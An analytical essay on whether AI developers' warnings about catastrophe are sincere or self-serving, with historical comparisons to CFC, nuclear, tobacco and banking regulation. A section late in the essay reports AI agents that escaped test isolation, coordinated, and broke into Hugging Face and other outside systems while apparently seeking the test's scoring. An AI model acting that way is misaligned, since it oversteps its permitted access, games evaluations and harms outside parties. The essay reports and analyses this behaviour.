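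He then returns to motives, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He advises readers to watch what AI developers do and ignore what they say. That is good advice, and it also applies to him, since his firm invests in AI start-ups and helped to pay for Leading the Future. The firm, also known as a16z, later extended the charge to advocacy groups, saying their work "often helps entrench the incumbents already in power". It gave this as its reason for building its own political programme.

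### The accusation against Anthropic

Some well-known AI researchers made similar accusations in 2023. In October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulatory capture, and said that academics who warned of extinction were giving them ammunition. He thought that if the lobbying succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI.

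Both men had stakes of their own. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and LeCun's employer, which was giving its models away, had more to lose than its rivals from rules against doing so. Their worry still has some merit, since liability for what strangers do with an open model could stop a developer from releasing one.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the accusation that drew the most attention. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible"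 for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

That second claim is hard to believe, given that state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year. The quarrel was also partly partisan. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Sacks called the company "left-wing" and accused it of hiring Democratic staff to lobby for President Biden's AI policies.

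Anthropic has something to gain from fear of AI. It presents itself as the careful developer, and worried customers have more reason to pay for care. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His response is little evidence about whether the company profits from its warnings.

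In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) sums up the charge as being that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic", and calls this convenient for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He is right, but the charge could still be true. To support it, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic's fears are exaggerated or that its executives don't share them, and his post did neither.

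### Warnings as advertising and distraction

Critics on the other side of politics think the warnings help companies escape regulation. Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates the harms of automated decisions. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he argues that tobacco companies sowed doubt about the harm they were doing, whereas AI executives point to a much bigger harm that hasn't happened. In his view, this makes politicians worry less about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and leads them to believe that only the companies can control what they have built.

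Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry, which really could cause catastrophes, always played them down. Fear could be bad for sales of nuclear power and still help sell AI, because the danger in AI often comes from the same ability that customers pay for. A model that can break into a bank's computers can also find the flaws that the bank needs to fix, whereas the risk of a meltdown doesn't make a nuclear plant's electricity any better. Warnings can also be more persuasive than promises, since a chief executive who says his product keeps him awake at night sounds less like a salesman than one who says it will cure every disease.

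If the warnings are advertisements, companies should talk freely about dangers that imply their products are very capable, such as hacking and loss of control. They should say much less about faults that make the product look bad or lead to lawsuits, such as false statements, biased decisions and harm to children. Kayser-Bril gives one example of this contrast. When Meta and YouTube were accused in court in early 2026 of designing addictive products, their experts said the evidence was too weak, much as tobacco companies had. A better test would compare everything each developer has published about each kind of danger, but nobody seems to have done this.

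His evidence from history is mixed. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. This is a fair complaint about Musk, who founded xAI that year. But a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, organised the letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign it. They signed a different statement that May, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and did not propose a pause.

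He also says that government documents from before 2023, such as American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks, but a White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the possibility of human extinction. It concluded, however, that such distant concerns should have little effect on policy. He is right that the subject moved from the margins to the centre very quickly. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' words about extinction in a speech, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up.

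There is some evidence that talk of extinction doesn't make people care less about AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to about 10,800 people in survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. The experiments didn't test whether members of a legislative committee, which can hold only a limited number of hearings, might still neglect one danger for the other.

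In 2026 the European Union delayed its rules on uses of AI such as hiring, but not those on catastrophic risks. Competitiveness and unfinished standards were reason enough for the delay without any talk of extinction, although the result resembles the one Kayser-Bril feared.

### Safety work in place of law

Companies could also use safety research to avoid regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 idea that programmers sometimes design software to reduce the burden of obeying the law. File-sharing networks, for example, let people copy music in ways that were hard to police under copyright law.

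A company can use technology to avoid an existing rule. In federated learning, a model learns from data that stay on users' phones or computers, so the developer never collects them. This can protect privacy, but Google told the EU in 2021 that such techniques would make it hard to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" in the draft AI Act. Yew and Judge make a similar point about synthetic data, which a computer generates to replace real examples. Adobe advertised its Firefly image generator as free of copyright problems, yet as much as 14 percent of the training data may have come from another AI system that had learned from real pictures.

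A company can also use technology to influence rules that don't exist yet. Yew and Judge's example is tests of AI models for dangerous abilities. Developers describe these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more safeguards. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same developers call the science of testing young. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called the science "nascent" in 2023 and asked the government to help develop it. More research then makes the companies' own tests look more scientific, which strengthens the case for leaving the matter to them.

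Governments and universities can add to this effect without meaning to. Britain's AI Security Institute often doesn't publish what it finds when it tests a model, or whether the company acted on the findings. The public may be reassured that experts have checked the model, even without seeing the results. Yew and Judge compare this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which earned fees from the banks whose bonds they rated and so had a reason to rate those bonds highly. The comparison fits private evaluators paid by developers better than it fits a government institute, although companies have given that institute support too.

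Yew and Judge argue that a safety technique can protect the public and shield a company from regulation at the same time, so officials should ask about both effects. They don't claim that the techniques fail or that companies have bad motives.

Developers' two statements about testing are also less contradictory than they seem, since a company can replace an outdated test more easily than a legislature can. But a law can require a company to publish its tests, run them and let outsiders check the results without specifying which tests to use. OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked Congress for some form of mandatory outside assessment, which goes further than the voluntary system that Yew and Judge describe.

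### People who are paid to worry

Safety organisations have stakes as well. Andreessen writes that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers", and that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread panic is probably a bootlegger. The argument is crude, and one of his examples is unfair. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed its link to a university that was supposedly paying people to attack AI and found a Stanford report that discussed AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

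A nonprofit that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would lose most of its donations if everyone believed the danger was small. Critics point out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, pays its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year. His defenders reply that he could probably earn that much elsewhere. An OpenAI safety researcher may earn more, including shares, so Yudkowsky has little financial reason to stay worried. He has also said that a donor gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind.

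Optimists about AI have more money at stake. A co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all valuable work, has acknowledged that he stands to profit far more from his optimism than Yudkowsky does from his pessimism. He says he formed his views before he had a company, and that friends and colleagues influence people's beliefs more than money does. If he's right about friends and colleagues, their influence could bias both camps. Someone who has spent 20 years among people who expect disaster would lose friends and standing, as well as a salary, by saying they were all wrong.

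Some donors to AI safety groups have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded AI safety groups for many years and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested in Anthropic. They may have invested because they wanted a careful developer to succeed, but anyone who owns shares in Anthropic gains if people believe both that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the company to trust with it. A group that accepts such a donor's money should say so when it comments on Anthropic or its rivals.

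### How good are the replies?

The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than any AI company. The mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 his former colleague I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

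These dates show that the companies didn't invent the warning to sell their products. They don't show why the companies repeat it now, since anyone can put an old, sincere warning to commercial use. Coming early also doesn't make a warning more likely to be accurate. I. J. Good, for example, thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

Others point to people who gave up money to speak out, or were ready to, such as Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on his employer. He was 75, so he gave up less of a career than they did. These people clearly mean what they say, but Andreessen already accepts that many who warn are sincere. His complaint is about executives, most of whom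 have become richer while issuing warnings.

How the companies responded to legislation is more relevant. If they wanted strict rules to keep competitors out, they could have supported SB 1047, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, writes that large parts of the industry pushed against even this narrow bill "with all their might". This counts against Ng's and LeCun's version of the charge, at least as it applies to OpenAI and Google.

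Companies' opposition to strict AI bills is consistent with Kayser-Bril's argument. A company could warn of catastrophe, get credit for being responsible, and then oppose any bill that would cost it much. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed expected regulatory capture to produce weak rules, so a company seeking capture would oppose a strict bill. Citing this opposition as evidence against self-interest also doesn't help Anthropic, which gave SB 1047 qualified support. Anthropic can better defend itself by pointing to the size thresholds in the laws it has backed.

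Critics can easily make the accusation of self-interest impossible to refute. If they treat a company that supports a bill as seeking regulatory capture and one that opposes it as a hypocrite, nothing a developer does can count in its favour. A fair critic should say in advance what an honest company would do. For example, it might support a law that costs it more than it costs smaller rivals, and continue to do so after legislators make the law stricter.

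### What does a stake prove?

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring shape of the benzene molecule after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but other chemists tested the idea and it was right. "Andreessen invests in AI, so AI is dangerous" commits the genetic fallacy, and so does "Anthropic sells AI, so its warnings are false".

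A stake does matter when we have to take someone's word for something. A judge can assess a lawyer's argument without knowing her fee, because all the steps of the argument are in front of him. But if an expert witness says that a signature is genuine and the judge can't tell for himself, it's reasonable to ask who is paying the expert. (Even the lawyer's argument may mislead him if she leaves out inconvenient facts, which is why courts hear from both sides.)

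Probability theory can show how much to discount someone's word. Suppose that half of all AI systems are safe and half are dangerous, and that an expert with no stake calls a safe system safe 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one safe 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 safe and 100 dangerous systems, she will call 90 of the safe ones and 20 of the dangerous ones safe. Of those 110 systems, 90 are safe, so her word raises the probability that a system is safe from 50 to 82 percent.

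An expert with a large shareholding might call a safe system safe 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one safe 80 percent of the time. If 100 of the 200 systems are safe, he calls 175 safe, and 95 of those actually are. His word therefore raises the probability that a system is safe from 50 percent to only 54 percent. He is right about safe systems slightly more often than she is, but his calling a system safe tells us almost nothing because he would probably have said the same of a dangerous one.

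His warnings, however, are strong evidence, which is why admissions against interest are so persuasive. He calls a dangerous system dangerous 20 percent of the time and a safe one dangerous only 5 percent of the time, so a warning from him raises the probability of danger to 80 percent. A warning from the expert with no stake would raise it only a little further, to 89 percent.

But if warnings attract investors, a developer has less reason to avoid false ones. Suppose it still warns about 20 percent of dangerous systems, but now also warns about 15 percent of safe ones. A warning then raises the probability of danger to only 57 percent.

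| Who speaks | What they say | How often they say it when it's true | How often when it's false | Probability that it's true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no stake | The system is safe | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Expert with a stake | The system is safe | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Developer whose warnings cost it money | The system is dangerous | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Developer whose warnings attract investors | The system is dangerous | 20% | 15% | 57% |

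All these rates are invented, but the argument about hype depends on the difference between the last two rows. A stake can make testimony worthless, in which case we should return to what we believed before hearing it, but it doesn't normally make the opposite claim more likely to be true. A company's reassurance would be evidence of danger only if the company said "safe" more often about dangerous systems than about safe ones.

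The effect of a warning also depends on what the listener believed beforehand. Someone who thought that 5 percent of such systems are dangerous should raise their estimate for this one to about 17 percent after the costly warning, and to about 7 percent after the one that attracts investors. Several warnings count separately only if they are independent. If three people each judged the system for themselves, and their warnings were as informative as the costly one, together they would move someone from even odds to 98 percent. If all three got their opinion from the same chief executive, their warnings should count as one, and the estimate should stay at 80 percent.

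Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could test whether warnings attract investors by looking at how the price moves in the hours after the company announces a danger. They would have to separate the warning's effect from that of other news, because companies often describe a model's dangers on the day they release it. The success of Anthropic's share offering shows only that the warnings in its prospectus didn't scare investors away.

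Until someone does this, an admission that could get a company sued deserves more weight than a chief executive's remark to an interviewer that AI might end civilization, even if both come from the same company.

### What can people check for themselves?

People can check some evidence without relying on testimony. Anyone can check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so Charles Jones's calculation of how much risk is worth taking doesn't depend on whether he owns AI shares. Anyone can read a bill to see which companies it covers and what it requires of them, and compare a company's lobbying reports with its executives' speeches. Researchers can download an open model and test it themselves. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company can compare its own records with the developer's account.

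People can also check predictions, if they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Andreessen asks what would falsify the claim that AI could destroy humanity. The question is fair, because nobody would survive to report that it had happened. But a developer that fears loss of control can make narrower predictions, such as how often next year's model will try to get around its restrictions in a particular test, and record them with an outsider before the test begins. Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate about biological attacks covered a period that is now over, but he spoke only of a possibility, so it is difficult to say whether he was right. Sceptics who are sure that AI will always be an obedient tool could also say how many break-ins by AI agents would change their minds.

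Other claims can't be checked yet. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives them access, and nobody can measure the chance that a system not yet built will escape control. Governments most need advice on these questions, and the people best placed to answer them usually have a stake in the answer. An official who has to rely on them could pay most attention to statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as a developer's admission that a new model isn't ready to sell, or an announcement by a safety organisation that relies on donations from worried people that a model turned out to be less dangerous than it had feared.

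## What has made other industries accept regulation?

Companies in several industries have fought regulation for years and then accepted it or asked for it. The chemical company DuPont did this with the regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Nuclear operators, cigarette makers and banks also came to accept regulation, but for different reasons, and the banks soon began to get some of the rules loosened.

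### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make these gases. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research. The company also warned that CFCs supported $8 billion of the US economy and 200,000 jobs.

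Some states and corporate customers acted against CFCs before the federal government did. Oregon banned them in aerosols, about a dozen states considered bills, and the consumer goods company Johnson Wax stopped using them in 1975. Federal agencies then phased out most aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, and US manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. DuPont learned from this that a rule applying only in the US could help its foreign competitors.

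DuPont spent about $70 million researching substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). It found several, but they were toxic or expensive, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were legal. When the threat of wider regulation faded around 1980, the company stopped the research.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1986 DuPont's scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company called for a worldwide limit on emissions, although it still saw no immediate danger. It thought substitutes could be ready in about five years if someone provided "the necessary incentives". A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by 2000. That was more than DuPont had wanted,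 but it supported the treaty.

In early March 1988, DuPont was selling $600 million worth of ozone-depleting chemicals a year, and its chairman said that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts. An international panel then reported that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3 percent over populated parts of the United States and Europe. Three weeks after the chairman's statement, DuPont announced that it would phase out the chemicals completely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

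### Evidence or profit?

DuPont later told a House committee that science had led it to act "voluntarily and unilaterally". Maxwell and Briscoe think that profit mattered too. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins. DuPont expected that substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and that few competitors could make them, but only regulation could create a market for them. Dialogue Earth reports that the head of DuPont's CFC business spoke in 1988 of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market", and that in 1980 the company had patented a way to make the leading substitute.

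Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, disagrees. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that DuPont's 1986 change of position was a response to scientific evidence and had nothing to do with substitutes. The company had done no more research on them since 1980, and the crucial breakthroughs came after governments had agreed to the 50 percent cuts. He traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. (Maxwell co-wrote a paper on the British response in the same journal that year, so he is probably one of the people Parson is criticising.)

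The two accounts can be reconciled. Maxwell and Briscoe's account requires only that DuPont expected to develop substitutes faster than its rivals, not that it had made a secret breakthrough, and its earlier research gave it a head start. DuPont's spending fits Parson's order of events, since it rose after the treaty, to more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989.

DuPont's reversal in March 1988 is the best evidence that science mattered. The evidence had changed in three weeks, while the likely profit from substitutes can't have changed much. However, DuPont also knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules, so it may have been responding to the science, the regulation it expected, or both. Substitutes also made the decision much cheaper than it would have been in 1975.

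DuPont still had a conflict of interest after accepting this rule. It opposed limits on some of its CFC substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though less. Congress restricted those substitutes anyway in 1990 and taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs. Meanwhile, electronics manufacturers learned to clean circuit boards without CFCs or DuPont's replacements. If DuPont had planned to profit from the treaty, it only partly succeeded.

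### Nuclear operators as hostages

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident threatened every company that owned a reactor, because the country could get its electricity in other ways. The head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*).

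That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, describes how it worked. Every two years, about 20 inspectors, some borrowed from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. Anyone whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

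Owners faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer charged plants with good grades lower premiums and required owners either to belong to INPO or to prove that they had equivalent oversight, and no owner ever left INPO. A federal law also made the companies pay for one another's accidents. In 2004 an owner could owe up to $95.8 million for each of its plants if the damage from an accident exceeded the primary insurance, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

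The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, couldn't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could. INPO's inspectors complained for years about Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where they had found workers asleep on the job, and the NRC eventually ordered it to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan to restart the plant, an INPO panel condemned the plan, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988.

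The plants became more reliable. Taylor and Wolak report that they produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010. Emergency shutdowns also became rarer. INPO was not the only cause, since companies merged and pricing rules increasingly rewarded owners for keeping their plants running. Safety was often profitable, because a reactor that breaks down earns nothing. But safety and profit can conflict when electricity is scarce. In the summer of 2011, the wholesale price in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant's operating costs were about $15. At that price, an owner who shut down a reactor because of a worrying fault would have lost almost $3,000 in profit for every megawatt-hour it didn't produce.

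The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputes that government oversight improved after the accident, pointing to "high priority" safety issues that stayed open for almost 20 years. INPO keeps its grades and reports from the public. It used to circulate the reports throughout the industry, but inspectors toned them down to avoid embarrassing powerful executives. INPO now shows each report only to the plant's owner, which made the inspectors franker but left outsiders less able to judge their work. AI companies that host outside evaluators will face the same choice between franker reports and more outside scrutiny.

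### What lawsuits did to tobacco

Tobacco companies had no safe substitute for cigarettes, and they faced no single disaster because smoking kills people one at a time. For decades they also won almost every lawsuit by arguing that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies couldn't argue that a state had chosen the risk, and other states soon filed similar suits. Internal papers from Brown & Williamson leaked the same year, and Minnesota's lawsuit forced the companies to hand over millions more pages.

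In June 1997 the tobacco companies offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation in return for protection from many kinds of lawsuit. When the Senate took up a bill that would have cost them more and given them less protection, they campaigned against it, and the bill failed. In November 1998 they settled with the states instead. Bommasani and colleagues estimate the settlement payments over the first 25 years at between $200 billion and $240 billion, and call the tobacco lawsuits the largest redistribution of the costs of corporate wrongdoing in American legal history.

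The settlement restricted advertising, closed the industry's research council and kept the documents public. Eleven months later, Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus on lung cancer. The companies raised their prices, so smokers paid much of the settlement's cost. States also passed laws to stop manufacturers that hadn't joined the settlement from undercutting those that had. Congress didn't give a federal agency broad power over cigarettes until 2009. Philip Morris backed that law, while smaller rivals complained that its limits on advertising would protect the market leader.

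### Banks and the rules of 2010

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The banks failed to prepare for a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the commission's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened supervision of large banks and brought much of the derivatives market under regulation.

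The act left many details to federal agencies. Taylor and Wolak count 235 rules that agencies had to write, with the financial industry heavily involved in the drafting. The agencies needed the banks' expertise, but each rule gave the banks another chance to ask for special treatment.

The banks got parts of the Dodd-Frank Act changed once public anger had faded. In 2014 Congress repealed most of a provision that would have pushed some derivatives trading out of banks with government-insured deposits. The New York Times had found that more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier House version reflected recommendations from Citigroup. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The head of Silicon Valley Bank had asked for a higher threshold, and his bank failed in March 2023 with about $200 billion.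 The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own weakened supervision. The old stress tests might still have missed the problem, because they put little emphasis on rising interest rates.

Taylor and Wolak suggest a reason banks never policed each other as nuclear operators did. A country can close its reactors but can't do without banks, so a careful bank could expect to survive a careless rival's collapse, perhaps with government help. It therefore had less reason than a nuclear operator to spend money on preventing one.

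### Which conditions mattered?

Five conditions recur in these cases, though none was present to the same degree in all of them:

| Condition | CFCs | Nuclear power | Tobacco | Finance | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute or a safer way to operate | Known but costly and unproven | Yes, and it often paid | No safe cigarette | Safer lending, at lower profit | For some dangers |
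| A visible disaster | Ozone hole | Three Mile Island | No single event | Crash of 2008 | Break-ins, but no catastrophe |
| Costly liability | Minor | Capped, but shared | Decisive | Mostly after the act | Growing but untested |
| Different local laws | State bills; fear of stricter US rules | Minor | Lawsuits by many states | Minor | Yes |
| Rules that bind competitors equally | Yes, by treaty | Yes, within the US | Mostly | Partly | Possible within the US, not worldwide |

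Four cases can't prove that any of these conditions caused an industry to accept regulation, especially because I chose only industries that accepted it. The US offshore drilling industry resisted a safety requirement despite a visible disaster and a known remedy, perhaps because the disaster had happened in another country. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, Britain made operators show how they would manage their hazards. Many companies in the Gulf of Mexico already did this in the North Sea, so they knew it was possible. Their US trade association still resisted a similar requirement for years, and regulators imposed one only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

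### Break-ins by AI agents

AI companies don't have a substitute for powerful models the way DuPont had one for CFCs. They can make some uses safer, for instance by giving only trusted customers a model's full hacking abilities, but nobody has a proven way to keep a much more capable system under control. If Parson is right about CFCs, a rule can push companies to find solutions that don't yet exist. But chemists in 1987 had a list of promising molecules to work through, and AI researchers have nothing as definite.

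The incidents of 2026 are AI's closest equivalent so far to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. About 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in July's break-in at Hugging Face, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages, and they seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Companies' agents have also entered other outside systems, including the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

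These incidents caused nothing like the loss of life people fear from AI, but they did attract investigators. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

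### Lawsuits and insurance

Parents have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and said she wasn't ready to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death.

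The lawsuits against Meta and YouTube over addictive design rest on a similar idea. US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs argue that the companies designed a harmful product. This argument may be even stronger against chatbot developers, because their own systems write the words.

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations that November. These changes address the harms alleged in the lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how the companies would respond to liability for a catastrophe. Cigarette makers faced claims from dozens of states for illnesses that had already happened, and no AI company yet faces anything comparable.

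Insurers could make AI companies take the risk of a catastrophe more seriously, but some have been trying to avoid covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. Exclusions leave companies to bear more of their own losses, which may make them more careful. But an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect AI companies, whereas the nuclear insurer based its premiums partly on the inspectors' grades.

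Congress could make AI developers pay for one another's accidents, as nuclear operators do. Suppose five developers share the cost of any accident equally, and the most careless one has a 5 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost $40 billion. Each developer would owe $8 billion for that accident, so the other four could each expect to lose an average of $400 million a year to their rival's carelessness and would have a good reason to pay for inspections. But the careless developer would owe $8 billion instead of $40 billion, so it would have less reason to be careful. Charging riskier developers more, as the nuclear insurer did, would reduce this problem.

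### What voters think

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (May 2025) predicted that public alarm would force politicians to regulate AI. It cited a survey in which 72 percent of US adults had concerns about the technology. That alarm was evident in NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 elections, in which two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. Voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry.

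AI also seems to have influenced how people voted. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, though it doesn't name the poll. People can call several issues major at once, and someone who objects to a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills rather than extinction. These results give politicians a reason to do something about AI, but they don't show that voters want audits of frontier models.

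Restrictions on data centres give AI companies a common problem. A city's ban on new ones affects careful and careless developers alike, so a company may suffer for a rival's mistakes, as nuclear operators did. But AI also resembles banking, because it will be harder to switch off as more businesses and governments depend on it. Developers that expect governments to keep them running have less reason to police one another.

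### Did the pressure change companies' positions?

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face and in the same week that Hawley opened his inquiry. It had already backed several state laws in June, so its support for some regulation began before both events. The elections came after the September statement, so their results can't explain it, although OpenAI could see from earlier polls that voters were worried.

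The June announcement doesn't rule out an effect from the incidents either. OpenAI's agents had already hijacked the German website that spring, so company officials may have expected trouble or concluded that the danger was real. As with DuPont in 1988, the same event could be both evidence of harm and a reason to expect regulation.

Differing state laws give OpenAI another reason to want a federal law, just as fear of stricter American rules gave DuPont a reason to want a treaty. But the treaty also bound DuPont's European competitors and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A US law could cover Chinese models sold in the United States, but not what Chinese companies build in China.

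Companies also responded differently to similar pressure. Anthropic had supported binding rules before any of the break-ins. Meta's chief executive saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown even after them, and Leading the Future, the super PAC funded by AI investors, kept campaigning for light regulation until the election. This suggests that public pressure alone did not determine companies' positions, which should otherwise have moved closer together.

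To separate the causes, researchers would need to see OpenAI executives' messages to each other from before June, which a lawsuit or one of the inquiries might reveal. It would also help to see what the company does when the pressure eases. The banks won their first big change to the Dodd-Frank Act four years after it passed. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, OpenAI's lobbying while officials write the detailed rules will be better evidence of its position than its September statement.
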